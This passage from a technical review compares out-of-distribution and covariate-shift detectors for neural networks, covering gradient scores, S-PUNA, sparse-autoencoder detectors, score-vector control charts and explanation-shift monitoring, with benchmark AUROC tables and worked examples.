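*From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues, 2026) compares learned and analytical detectors on covariate shift. It doesn't test GradNorm or the newer gradient detectors, but its results show how much training on anomalies helps in general.

The experiments use ImageNet as the ordinary data and four variants of it as the shifted data. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs collected in the same way as the originals, and GenImage contains AI-generated pictures of ImageNet classes. ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-C contains corrupted copies of ImageNet images.

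Their tables group the detectors as unsupervised, supervised and generative. The only one listed as supervised is DisCoPatch, which Caetano and colleagues themselves call unsupervised. The disagreement is about what counts as a label. DisCoPatch trains on images labelled real or fake, but its makers need only ordinary images because the generative model generates the fakes.

Other results in the paper give a clearer comparison. They include results for an ordinary classifier trained on labelled examples of the same shift it is tested on, and for S-PUNA, the paper's own detector, which is trained on ordinary images and an unlabelled pool that contains some shifted ones. The table gives AUROC, and the S-PUNA column shows the range of scores when the detector is trained on each of the other three shifts.

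| Test images | Classifier trained on this shift | S-PUNA trained on another shift | DisCoPatch | Best of 14 post hoc scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 97.1% | 62.8–89.7% | 90.6% | 58.6% |
| GenImage | 99.6% | 56.8–91.0% | 92.9% | 60.5% |
| ImageNet-R | 97.9% | 71.2–81.7% | 72.0% | 87.1% |
| ImageNet-C | 99.9% | 68.2–72.6% | 77.7% | 79.7% |

A classifier trained on the shift it is tested on beats every post hoc score by at least 10 points. When trained on the same shift, S-PUNA averages 98.2%, compared with 98.6% for the classifier.

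S-PUNA gives mixed results when it is trained on one shift and tested on another. On ImageNet-V2 and GenImage, where the post hoc scores are close to chance, it beats them in five of the six cases. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C, the best post hoc score beats it in all six. Training on corruptions transfers worst, with an average AUROC of 64% on the other three shifts.

The post hoc column somewhat overstates how well those scores perform, because it picks the best of 14 after the test. One S-PUNA result is also doubtful. For the detector trained on ImageNet-V2, the reported FPR95 on GenImage is 0.36%, which would require an AUROC of at least 94.7%, but the reported AUROC is 91.0%.

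Caetano and colleagues report an AUROC of 95.5% for DisCoPatch on ImageNet-C, almost 18 points higher than the 77.7% in the table, which comes from another group's test. The two groups may have used different corruptions or image sizes. Even in the second test, DisCoPatch had a lower FPR95 than any of the 14 post hoc scores (46% compared with at least 66%), so AUROC alone understates how well it performs against them.

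The gradient classifier from the 2023 paper also failed on a new kind of anomaly. After training on images from one multi-step attack, it detected five other pixel-level attacks with AUROCs between 90% and 98%. But on images with inverted colours, it reached only 61% with a ResNet and 58% with a DenseNet. Detectors trained on inverted images reached about 90%.

It isn't clear whether the trained detector did worse than plain confidence, which needs no detector training, because two papers report different AUROCs for plain confidence on the inverted images with the ResNet. The 2023 paper reports 79%, whereas Lee and colleagues reported 52% a year earlier.

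### Data and upkeep

Collecting anomalies is often the hardest part of training a detector, and S-PUNA shows one way to avoid labelling them. Its unlabelled pool could come from the inputs that a deployed model receives:

1. Find the 30 images in the pool that are furthest from the training images in an inner layer, and treat them as shifted. Treat the nearest 30 as ordinary.
2. Add the images that most resemble each group, 1,500 per group at a time.
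3. Stop when the encodings of the shifted group become less varied in direction, which suggests that ordinary images are entering it.
4. Train a small classifier on the two groups.

The pool still has to contain shifted inputs. The average AUROC fell from 98.2% when they made up half the pool to 91.6% when they made up only 5%.

Replacing or retraining the main model changes its gradients, so a detector that uses them needs updating too:

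| Detector | Extra data needed | After the main model changes |
|---|---|---|
| GradNorm | None | Reset the threshold |
| ODIN, FOLD | OOD validation images | Search for new settings and reset the threshold |
| Classifier on gradient norms | Labelled anomalies | Recompute all the norms and retrain |
| Autoencoders on saliency maps | None | Recompute all the maps and retrain one autoencoder per class |
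| Autoencoder on camera images | None | Nothing |

Retraining the gradient classifier takes little compute because it is small, but the owner has to keep the anomalies and run a backward pass on each one. A model with a different number of layers produces a different number of norms, so the old classifier couldn't take them as input.

The saliency autoencoders would be much harder to maintain for a large model. On MNIST, each has about 100,000 weights. The same design for 224 × 224 colour images would need about 19 million weights per class, or 19 billion for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A shared or convolutional autoencoder would be more practical, but Ko and Lim didn't test one.

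An autoencoder on camera images avoids this upkeep because it doesn't use the main model. SelfOracle, from *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), is a detector of this kind. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* describes this independence as SelfOracle's main weakness, since the detector's only connection to the driving model is their shared training data. It would therefore raise the same alarms for two driving models that fail on different inputs.

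Setting a detector's threshold on ordinary data alone doesn't guarantee the intended false-alarm rate. With thresholds set for false-alarm rates of 5% and 1%, SelfOracle's actual rates outside normal conditions were about 10% and 5%. Analytical scores whose thresholds are set on ordinary data have the same problem. They can also lose accuracy when the model changes, as GradNorm did under newer training recipes.

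### Tuning is also a kind of training

Many analytical detectors are also tuned on OOD examples. Under the benchmark procedure that Krumpl and colleagues followed, these examples are used to choose one of eight combinations of temperature and step size for ODIN, and one of ten values of α for FOLD. Training the gradient classifier uses them to set 2,500 weights. Choosing among so few options leaves far less room to overfit than training does, but FOLD's average lead over nearest neighbours still disappeared without OOD tuning.

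The full version of the Mahalanobis detector lies between analytical scores and trained detectors. It combines distances from several layers, usually weighting them with a logistic regression trained on ordinary and anomalous examples. In the 2023 paper, it detected one multi-step attack on the ResNet perfectly when its settings came from that attack. With settings from a closely related attack, its AUROC fell to 74%. On the DenseNet, this change made no difference.

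Design choices that don't look like settings can also be tuned. Gabetni and colleagues chose the sixth block of their network for S-PUNA after measuring how well each block separated ImageNet from the same four shifted collections they used in the tests. The choice of block mattered little, since a late block averaged 97.0% instead of 98.2%. The number of starting images mattered far more, with AUROC on ImageNet-V2 falling from 96% to 50% when they used 100 per group instead of 50. A user with no labelled shifts would have no obvious way to notice the drop.

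Few recent studies compare learned and analytical detectors under the same conditions, and fewer still do so with gradients. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* evaluates both a learned confidence score and GradNorm, but the two differ in signal as well as method. A fair test would give both kinds of detector the same gradients and OOD examples, then evaluate them on a type of anomaly that neither had used.

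## Can they notice subtle changes in a single input?

A subtly unusual input may show either a new class that resembles a known one, such as a coyote given to a network trained only on cats and dogs, or a familiar class that looks slightly different, such as a dog photographed through a scratched lens. The near-OOD sets in the standard benchmarks consist of new classes, so a detector's score on them is poor evidence of how well it detects changes like the scratched lens.

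### New classes that resemble known ones

Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, ran GradNorm, ODIN and many other post hoc detectors on OpenOOD. These are AUROCs for the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K:

| Detector | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 76.02% | 85.23% |
| Energy | 75.89% | 89.47% |
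| ODIN | 74.75% | 89.47% |
| GradNorm | 72.96% | 90.25% |
| Nearest neighbours | 71.10% | 90.18% |

All four alternatives beat confidence on far-OOD images, but none does on near-OOD images. Zhang and colleagues sorted these sets by how difficult they were for detectors, which explains the lower scores in the near column but not the change in ranking. GradNorm probably drops because a coyote activates about as many features as a dog, so the encoding norm in its score does little to distinguish them.

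GradNorm did much worse on CIFAR-10, with a near-OOD AUROC of 54.90% against 88.03% for confidence. Other kinds of detector helped little on ImageNet. The best near-OOD result there was 78.17%, from ASH, only two points above confidence.

### Familiar classes that look different

Gabetni and colleagues tested 14 post hoc detectors on covariate shift, using a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. They call ImageNet-V2 and GenImage near shifts and the other two sets far shifts. The table shows AUROC for six of the detectors:

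| Detector | ImageNet-V2 | GenImage | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 57.5% | 59.2% | 74.7% | 67.0% |
| Energy | 54.3% | 53.2% | 73.7% | 72.5% |
| GEN | 58.0% | 57.7% | 79.7% | 82.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 58.6% | 59.4% | 75.1% | 86.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 58.3% | 59.5% | 75.0% | 86.0% |
| Generalized ODIN | 53.6% | 56.2% | 68.8% | 63.8% |

None of the 14 detectors did much better than chance on the near shifts. Each had an FPR95 above 90% on both sets, and random guessing gives 95%.

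This test doesn't include GradNorm or the original ODIN. The most similar method tested is Generalized ODIN, which had the lowest AUROC of all 14 methods on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-R. This is weak evidence about gradients, because Generalized ODIN was designed for a classifier with a specially trained output layer. The table also contains an error or results from a faulty run. ASH and SCALE reshape activations before computing energy, yet both have exactly the same results as plain energy on both datasets.

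The comparison between near and far shifts is partly circular. Gabetni and colleagues support these labels with the distance between the average encodings of ImageNet and each shifted dataset. Several of the detectors also use distances between encodings, so near shifts should be harder for them to detect.

Detectors that don't use the classifier's predictions also did poorly on ImageNet-V2. Twelve anomaly detectors, most of which model the transformer's features directly, scored between 50% and 55%. Three methods based on generative models did slightly better than the post hoc detectors, at 62% to 63%. Some anomaly detectors did well on corruptions, scoring up to 86% on ImageNet-C, but none exceeded 64% on ImageNet-R.

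Some shifts are too small for any detector to find in one image. If ordinary and shifted images are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

½ (1 − TV)

where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. With a TV of 0.2, even a detector that knew both distributions exactly would be wrong 40% of the time. Pooling many images can get around this limit.

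A classifier trained on labelled examples of the ImageNet-V2 shift reached an AUROC of 88% with features from a ResNet-50, so the images contain a usable signal that the post hoc scores miss. That signal may be uninteresting, such as traces of how the files were resized or compressed.

The same weakness appears with text. Li and colleagues used a language model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another, with 96% accuracy on the kind of data it was trained on. They tested it on sentence pairs from SNLI, another dataset for the same task. Thresholds on confidence and similar scores, set to accept 95% of ordinary pairs, also accepted more than 95% of the SNLI pairs.

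### Gradient scores on BROAD

Mondal and colleagues provide the most direct test of gradient scores under covariate shift. They ran 21 post hoc detectors on a ResNet-50 with eight shifted datasets: ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and five from the BROAD benchmark. BROAD contains images generated by Stable Diffusion and BigGAN, photographs to which several labels apply, and two sets of images altered to mislead a network.

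The table gives AUROC for the six sets without deliberate attacks, and their average:

| Detector | V2 | C | R | Stable Diffusion | BigGAN | Several labels | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 58.5% | 78.5% | 80.5% | 69.9% | 41.4% | 70.1% | 66.5% |
| Energy | 58.6% | 82.5% | 87.0% | 73.1% | 42.4% | 66.2% | 68.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.4% | 85.0% | 87.6% | 73.0% | 37.9% | 53.9% | 65.6% |
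| ODIN | 57.6% | 76.8% | 85.5% | 78.6% | 44.3% | 69.4% | 68.7% |
| GradNorm | 54.4% | 80.1% | 69.7% | 55.4% | 75.6% | 51.1% | 64.4% |

No detector reached 59% on ImageNet-V2, almost the same ceiling as with the vision transformer. Over all eight sets, ODIN ranked 13th and GradNorm 17th. Without the two attack sets, ODIN ranked fourth and GradNorm was still 17th. All the detectors kept the settings that worked best on images of unknown classes, so ODIN might do better with a step size tuned for covariate shift.

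GradNorm's closed form explains much of its uneven record. Fifteen of the 21 detectors scored below 50% on the BigGAN images, so they rated generated pictures as more ordinary than real photographs. BigGAN generates a picture from a class label, which probably yields typical examples that the network classifies with confidence. GradNorm's output term should make the same mistake, so its 75.6% on these images must come from the encoding norm, which is evidently smaller for generated pictures. GradNorm did worse than confidence on ImageNet-R and the Stable Diffusion images, so the encoding norm made detection worse on those sets.

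The results on photographs with several labels also fit GradNorm's formula, because its output term changes little when the network is unsure between two labels. GradNorm's AUROC on these photographs was close to chance, while confidence had the highest AUROC of all 21 detectors. Whether the high score is a success is debatable, because Li and colleagues treat flagging such photographs as a mistake when they come from the training distribution.

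Temperature scaling had the highest average over all eight sets, 71.7%, but that result looks doubtful. Its AUROC on BigGAN images was 62%, whereas confidence and the largest logit both scored about 42%. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant, which would normally give a result close to those two. The whole row resembles the one for ASH, so it may belong to a different detector.

### Why confidence misses changes the network learned to ignore

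Suppose the training data include each photograph and a blurred copy with the same label. The loss is lowest when the network gives both images the same high probability for that label. As training approaches this point, blur stops affecting the probabilities, so the network's confidence can no longer reveal it. Li and colleagues add that architectures are often also designed to make the output insensitive to certain changes. Convolutional networks, for example, respond to an object in much the same way wherever it appears in the image.

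If the encodings match as well, every score computed from the last layer fails, including GradNorm, last-layer ExGrad, the default GradPCA and FOLD. Gradients from elsewhere in the network may still differ. In the two-pixel network from the first section, the images (1, 2) and (0, 3) have the same encoding. With "cat" as the target, their gradients are:

| | Image (1, 2) | Image (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|
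| Encoding | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Confidence | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Last-layer gradient, cat's weights | (−0.14, 0) | (−0.14, 0) |
| Input gradient | (−0.05, −0.05) | (−0.05, −0.05) |
| First-layer gradient, active unit's weights | (−0.05, −0.09) | (0, −0.14) |

Only the first-layer parameter gradient differs, because it is the error multiplied by the pixels. Its L1 norm is 0.14 for both images, so a detector would have to use its direction.

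Real networks always respond somewhat to blur and style, which is why detectors still score around 80% on ImageNet-C. But *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) reports signs that a vision transformer loses some of this information, as expected. In a two-dimensional map of the transformer's features, corrupted images largely overlapped with ordinary ones at the last layer. At layers 4 and 7 they were easier to separate, and images with the same type of corruption clustered together.

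Their detector, SAID, uses these earlier layers through sparse autoencoders, which are networks that re-express a layer's activations as a long list of features with only a few active at once:

1. Train one sparse autoencoder per chosen layer on the activations of ordinary images.
2. Store each class's average feature list at each layer.
3. For a new image, compute the cosine similarity between its list and the average for the predicted class. If the average is (4, 3, 0, 0), an image with (4, 3, 0, 0) scores 1 and one with (0, 3, 4, 0) scores 0.36.
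4. Average the similarities over the layers, and flag the image if the result is low.

Karmacharya and colleagues compared SAID with seven other post hoc detectors, none of which uses gradients, on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-ES, which varies lighting and camera settings. They report that SAID had the best average on both a vision transformer and a ResNet-50. Adding intermediate layers improved SAID on every dataset, though ImageNet-C was easiest to detect in earlier layers and ImageNet-R in the last one. Nearest-neighbour detection gained even more than SAID from the added layers, whether it used autoencoder features or raw activations, so much of the benefit comes from the layers themselves.

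Earlier layers are less useful for detecting inputs from new classes that resemble the training classes. On SSB-hard, a near-OOD set, SAID had an AUROC of 64% with the ResNet-50, compared with 73% for the largest logit.

S-PUNA, which Gabetni and colleagues trained on partly shifted data, did almost as well with late features as with middle ones, so late features still contain most of the signal in these tests, but the fixed scores don't use it. Whole-network gradients could be better suited to covariate shift than GradNorm because they combine information from every layer. None of these three comparisons includes Wu and colleagues' projections or GradPCA on earlier layers.

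### Do gradients escape the "wrong questions" argument?

Li and colleagues argue that post hoc detectors don't measure the probability that an input came from a different distribution. Confidence scores measure uncertainty about which known label fits, and feature distance measures how atypical the encoding is. They conclude that better formulas can't fix this, because the classifier never had to learn what separates its training data from everything else.

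The argument applies fully to gradient scores from the last layer, which contain only the encoding and the prediction. Gradients from earlier layers may contain more information, but someone still has to decide which parts of it matter. When Li and colleagues used OOD images to choose the most useful directions in the encoding, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance on ImageNet rose by more than 10 points on average. However, the directions that were best for one OOD set made detection worse on others.

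GradPCA and similar detectors face the same difficulty, because they choose directions using training data alone. One of Li and colleagues' own examples shows why this matters. Ordinary data are single numbers from a bell curve centred on 0, and OOD data come from an equally wide curve centred on 2. The model is a bell curve with a mean μ, which training sets to 0. The gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to μ is then simply x, which gives these AUROCs:

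| Score | OOD centred on 2 | OOD centred on −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 86% | 86% |
| Size of the gradient | 86% | 86% |
| Gradient with its sign | 92% | 8% |

The size of the gradient ranks inputs exactly as the likelihood does. The signed gradient is the best possible score for the first shift and a very poor one for the second. So the gradient contains the right information, but the ordinary data doesn't show which sign to treat as unusual.

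Some detectors, such as those based on the Laplace approximation, use uncertainty about the weights. Li and colleagues also point out that this uncertainty vanishes as training data accumulate, although OOD inputs still exist. In their experiment with a last-layer Laplace approximation, detection got worse as the training set grew.

This objection is weaker against a score that uses the variance alone, as in the two-weight example from the section on curvature. With 99 training images of (1, 0), the variance was 0.01 for (1, 0) and 9.01 for (1, 3). With a million such images, the variances would be about 0.000001 and 9, because the images still don't constrain the second weight. If the second pixel had varied by about 0.01 in training, a million images would reduce the variance for (1, 3) to about 0.09. That is still tens of thousands of times the variance for (1, 0), so (1, 3) would still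 rank as more unusual.

Li and colleagues appear to have scored inputs by the confidence of the averaged prediction, which combines uncertainty about the weights with uncertainty about the label. As weight uncertainty shrinks, label uncertainty dominates the score. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against the combined score than against the variance score, though the variance score can still miss shifts that don't depend on poorly constrained weights.

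### Should a detector flag these changes at all?

The full-spectrum test from Yang, Zhou and Liu counts covariate-shifted images of known classes as ordinary, while BROAD counts them as OOD. Suppose a detector receives 1,000 ordinary photographs, 1,000 paintings of known classes and 1,000 photographs of unknown classes, and flags 50, 600 and 700 of them:

| Convention | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
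|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings count as OOD | 1,300 | 50 | 96% |
| Paintings count as ordinary (full-spectrum) | 700 | 650 | 52% |

Li and colleagues mostly favour tolerance. A hospital would usually prefer a model that reads scans from another hospital's machine correctly to one that only flags them. Li and colleagues also found that training a network to be uncertain about a set of outlier images, which is one way to improve detection, reduced its accuracy on covariate-shifted images by more than 10%.

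Mondal and colleagues want detectors to flag covariate shift because it can make a network's answers unreliable. Gabetni and colleagues add that users may want to detect the change for its own sake, for example to find AI-generated images or a failing sensor. In one of their experiments, fine-tuning a classifier on a mixture of 25% clean and 75% corrupted images reduced its accuracy from 87.5% to 81.4%. Removing the images that S-PUNA flagged raised it to 85.8%.

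The two sides want alarms for different purposes. Someone deciding whether to trust one answer needs an alarm only if that answer is likely to be wrong, so a correctly classified painting shouldn't trigger one. Someone monitoring a camera wants to know when its images change, even if every answer is still correct.

Existing scores don't separate these purposes well. On the ResNet-50, confidence, energy, ODIN and nearest neighbours all had a higher AUROC for ImageNet-R's renditions of known classes than for the near-OOD photographs, which show unknown classes that resemble known ones. A full-spectrum test would penalise this. Of the five scores, only GradNorm had a lower AUROC for the renditions (70%) than for the unknown classes (73%), but its AUROC for the corrupted images in ImageNet-C was higher than both, at 80%.

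## Can many inputs together reveal a shift that no single input shows?

Suppose a detector's score follows a bell curve on ordinary inputs, and a slightly dirty lens raises every score by 0.1 standard deviations. A random shifted input then outscores a random ordinary one only about 53% of the time, so the detector is nearly useless on single inputs. Averaging helps because the random variation in the mean of n independent scores shrinks in proportion to √n, while the shift stays the same size. A two-sided test at the 5% level detects a shift of d standard deviations 80% of the time when

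n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / d)²

| Shift in standard deviations | AUROC for one input | Inputs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 51.4% | about 3,140 |
| 0.1 | 52.8% | about 785 |
| 0.2 | 55.6% | about 196 |
| 0.5 | 63.8% | about 31 |

These numbers apply when the ordinary mean and spread are known, every input shifts, and the inputs are independent. If only a tenth of the inputs shift, the mean moves a tenth as far and the test needs a hundred times as many inputs. Consecutive video frames show almost the same scene, so 785 frames contain much less information than 785 unrelated photographs.

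Some scores that failed on single images could still detect a shift across a batch. On ImageNet-V2, confidence had an AUROC of 58.5% with a ResNet-50. If its scores followed bell curves of equal width, about 85 images would be enough to detect the shift. GradNorm's AUROC was only about four points lower, at 54.4%, but it would need about 320 images under the same assumption.

A two-sided batch test also works when we don't know in advance whether a shift will raise or lower the score. Networks tended to be more confident on BigGAN's generated pictures than on real photographs, which made the generated pictures look more ordinary, but a two-sided test on average confidence would still detect the rise.

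### Averaging the gradient with its signs

Averaging the norms of a batch's gradients loses most of the signal that averaging the gradients themselves would keep. In Li and colleagues' bell-curve example from the previous section, the gradient is simply the input x. If the standard deviation is 1 and the true centre moves from 0 to 0.1, the average gradient moves by 0.1 standard deviations, so 785 inputs are enough to detect the shift. The average squared gradient moves only from 1 to 1.01, which is 0.007 of its standard deviation, so detecting the shift from it would take about 157,000 inputs.

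Statisticians call the signed gradient the score vector:

s(x, y) = ∇ log p(y | x)

The derivatives are with respect to the weights, and y is the true label. This is the gradient of the usual classification loss with its sign reversed.

On data like the training data, the average score vector should be close to zero for two reasons. First, training adjusts the weights until the average gradient vanishes. Second, if the model's probabilities for an input are correct, the expected score for that input is zero, because the gradients of log p cancel when weighted by the model's own probabilities.

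*Concept Drift Monitoring and Diagnostics of Supervised Learning Models via Score Vectors* (Zhang, Bui and Apley, 2020) uses this property to detect concept drift, a change in the relationship between inputs and labels. Unlike in covariate shift, the inputs may look exactly as before.

Suppose a lender's model has one weight for each of two groups of 1,000 customers. It predicts a 2% chance of default for each customer in group A and 4% for each in group B, so it classifies everyone as a non-defaulter. Then the groups swap default rates. For each customer, the score for their group's weight is the outcome (1 for default, 0 otherwise) minus the predicted probability.

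| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults in group A | 20 | 40 |
| Defaults in group B | 40 | 20 |
| Classification errors | 60 | 60 |
| Average score, group A | 0 | +0.02 |
| Average score, group B | 0 | −0.02 |

The error rate doesn't change, although the model is now wrong about both groups. The score vector shows the change and which weight should move in which direction. Zhang, Bui and Apley argue that, for a broad class of models and small changes, the average score moves if and only if the relationship between inputs and labels changes.

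That result assumes the model can represent the true relationship. Real networks only approximate it, so their errors may cancel over the training inputs but not over a different mix of inputs. Covariate shift could then move the average score as well.

Regularisation, which penalises large weights during training, also keeps the average gradient of the log-likelihood from being exactly zero. In practice, monitoring methods therefore compare new gradients with an average measured on ordinary data. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026) does this for a model used in 3D printing, to avoid assuming that the average is zero.

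### Watching the average over time

Zhang, Bui and Apley watch the score vector with a control chart, a tool that factories use to notice when a process changes. It has four steps:

1. Train the model on one part of the data and compute score vectors on another part.
2. Keep a running average that gives recent inputs more weight: zₜ = λsₜ + (1 − λ)zₜ₋₁.
3. Measure how far the running average is from the ordinary average s̄, using the covariance matrix Σ of the scores: T² = (zₜ − s̄)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (zₜ − s̄).
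4. Raise an alarm when T² exceeds a limit that ordinary data rarely exceed.

Step 3 has the same form as the Fisher-weighted norm from the section on curvature, but uses a running average instead of a single input. With λ = 0.001, this average varies about as much as the mean of 2,000 independent inputs. If one component shifts by 0.1 of its standard deviation across inputs, that shift is about 4.5 standard deviations of the average.

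They tested the chart on 196,587 credit card customers of a large financial company. The models, trained on data from 2003 to 2005, predicted whether a customer would default within nine months of opening an account. The alarm limits were set using data from 2006, and monitoring ran from January 2007 to August 2008, during the subprime mortgage crisis. The score chart signalled consistently from about March 2007, while a similar chart of the error rate did so only from about January 2008, ten months later. Logistic regression and a small neural network gave similar results.

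The error rate was a fairly weak baseline because it ignores how confident each prediction was. A stronger one would be the average difference between outcomes and predicted probabilities, which in logistic regression is the score for the intercept (the constant term). The chart for that score showed no obvious drift. A clear upward drift appeared only after Zhang, Bui and Apley multiplied the score vector by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, a step that separates the effects of correlated inputs. A single overall comparison of predicted and actual defaults would therefore probably have missed the change. However, this evidence comes from only one company and one crisis.

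The method is harder to apply to large networks. The covariance matrix has a row and a column for every weight, and it has no inverse if there are fewer inputs than weights. Zhang, Bui and Apley suggest adding a small constant to its diagonal or monitoring only some of the weights. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) describes score vectors as less practical for models with thousands of weights. Its method checks whether predicted probabilities match how often the outcomes occur, which requires labels but no access to the model's internals.

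Monitoring only the last layer would be a reasonable compromise. The score for that layer is each logit's error times the encoding, so computing it takes only a forward pass and the label. The average score is zero when the errors have no linear relationship with the encoding's features. A shift that makes the network overconfident only when a certain feature is active would change that feature's entries in the average.

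### Finding when the change happened

A control chart monitors a model whose weights stay fixed. Liu, Salmon and Harchaoui (2021), in *Score-Based Change Detection for Gradient-Based Learning Machines*, instead fit one model to a whole sequence and test whether its best weights changed partway through. If they did, the fitted weights are a compromise between the best weights for each part, and the scores before the change have the opposite direction to those after it.

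The test adds up the scores after each possible change point, measures the size of the sum using the curvature of the likelihood, and takes the largest result. A second version looks for changes in only a few weights, and it needs a strict threshold because it tries many combinations of weights and times. For a model with 101 weights and 1,000 observations, a change in one weight counts only if chance would produce it at most about 6 times in 100 million.

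Both versions were tried on subtitles from two polite television shows, *Friends* and *Modern Family*, and two rude ones, *The Sopranos* and *Deadwood*. Each trial joined two seasons and tested whether the language changed at the join. Both versions detected all 32 changes between polite and rude shows. In the 32 pairs with no change in rudeness, the version for all weights raised 27 false alarms and the version for a few weights raised 11.

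Ten of those 11 pairs joined two different shows, such as *The Sopranos* and *Deadwood*, so the text probably did change, but not in rudeness. A score test can therefore correctly detect a change without showing whether the property the user cares about has changed.

### What is lost without labels

Computing the true score requires the true label, which may arrive late or never. In the credit data, it took nine months to confirm that a customer hadn't defaulted, so most of the customers behind the March 2007 alarm had opened their accounts around the middle of 2006. For an input from a new class, such as the airplane shown to a cat-dog classifier, the score doesn't exist, because the model has no probability for the correct label.

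The model's own predictions can't fully replace labels. Averaging the score over the model's predicted probabilities gives exactly zero for every input, however unusual. Using the predicted class gives a non-zero gradient, but it depends only on the input and the weights. In the lending example, the predicted label is "no default" for everyone, so the average scores are −0.02 for group A and −0.04 for group B both before and after the default rates swap.

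Gradients with predicted labels therefore can't detect pure concept drift. They can still detect a change in the inputs if it moves the average gradient, so the method becomes a batch version of the detectors in earlier sections. The reference average also has to come from ordinary data with predicted labels, because there's no longer any reason to expect that average to be zero.

### Drift in explanations

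Another way to work without labels is to watch the model's attributions. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, define explanation shift as a difference between the distribution of a model's attributions on new data and on data like its training data. They use Shapley values, which measure how much the prediction changes when a feature becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known. For a linear model with independent features, the value for feature j is

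Sⱼ = aⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ)

Here aⱼ is the feature's weight and μⱼ is the feature's average. The weight is also the input gradient, so in this case the attribution is the gradient times the feature's distance from its average.

The detector works as follows:

1. Compute attributions for held-out ordinary data and for the new batch.
2. Train a simple classifier on half of them to tell old attributions from new ones.
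3. Measure its AUROC on the other half. A value near 50% means that it found no shift.
4. Inspect the classifier's weights to see which features' contributions changed.

This detector needs no examples of anomalies because it is trained from scratch for each batch, with the batch itself as the second class.

Three examples from Mougan and colleagues show how attributions differ from inputs and predictions:

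| Change in the data | Each input alone | Predictions | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| An input that doesn't affect the target moves | Changed | Same | Same |
| Two inputs become correlated | Same | Changed | Changed |
| Two inputs swap ranges | Changed | Same | Changed |

In the first example, the model does not use the third input, so that input's attribution stays at about zero even when its values rise by one standard deviation. A test on the inputs would flag this shift even though it does not affect the model's behaviour.

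The second example is the reverse case. The target is x₁x₂, the product of two inputs that each average zero, and the shift raises their correlation from 0 to 0.2. With 50,000 samples from each distribution, tests on the separate inputs detected no shift (p-values of 0.33 and 0.60), while tests on the attributions gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷. The attributions shift because each input is assigned about half of the product, and the average product rises from 0 to 0.2.

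In this example, only the joint distribution of the inputs shifts. For a fixed model and attribution method, each input always has the same attributions, so the distribution of attributions can't change unless the joint distribution of the inputs does.

In the third example, the model adds two inputs. The first normally lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 1 and 2, and then the ranges swap. The inputs (0.3, 1.6) and (1.6, 0.3) both give a prediction of 1.9, but the attributions change from (−0.2, +0.1) to (+1.1, −1.2).

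A simpler test of the predictions gives the right answer in the first two cases, and a simpler test of the separate inputs does so in the third. The advantage of attributions is that one test handles all three cases and points to the features responsible.

### How well does explanation shift work on real data?

Mougan and colleagues trained a model on 2014 census data from California to predict whether a person's commute takes more than 20 minutes. They then applied the detector to 2018 data from across the United States. California in 2018 differed least from the original data and Puerto Rico differed most, mainly because of citizenship status. The ordering is plausible, but it doesn't show whether the model became less accurate in the places with the largest shifts.

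In a test on artificial data with a changing correlation, the detector was more sensitive than classifiers trained on the raw inputs or on the predictions. Part of this advantage may come from the choice of classifier. The detector used logistic regression, which can't detect a change in correlation from raw inputs whose averages stay the same. If the classifier trained on raw inputs was also a logistic regression, a more flexible one might have been as sensitive as the detector.

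The experiments used decision trees on tabular data, and Mougan and colleagues say it's an open question whether the approach is useful for images or text. They also acknowledge that it can't detect concept drift. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) shows that attributions can reveal concept drift, but this requires training a second model on new labelled data and comparing it with the first.

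### When an important feature shifts harmlessly

Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024) report in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* that two commercial monitoring services, Amazon SageMaker and Google Vertex AI, track attributions and treat changing importance scores as a sign that performance may be falling. One test of this kind, which Mougan Navarro uses as a baseline, compares the old and new rankings of features by importance. This test can miss large changes in the scores. If the importance of three features changes from 50%, 30% and 20% to 80%, 15% and 5%, their order stays the same and the test shows no drift.

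Decker and colleagues object that changing attributions aren't a reliable sign of worse performance. An important feature can shift without doing harm if the model handles the new values well. Suppose a model correctly prices flats at a fixed amount per square metre. When larger flats come onto the market, the attributions for floor area rise, but its predictions are still right. They add that attribution methods can react to small changes in the input, so the attributions on shifted data may be unreliable.

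Their alternative, called Explanatory Performance Estimation (XPE), attributes the estimated change in performance to the features that shifted:

1. Match each new input with a similar input from the original data. The matching uses optimal transport, which pairs up two collections at the lowest total cost.
2. Create hybrids in which only some features have their new values and the rest come from the matched original.
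3. Run the model on the hybrids and estimate its loss on each.
4. Use Shapley values to divide the estimated change in loss among the features.

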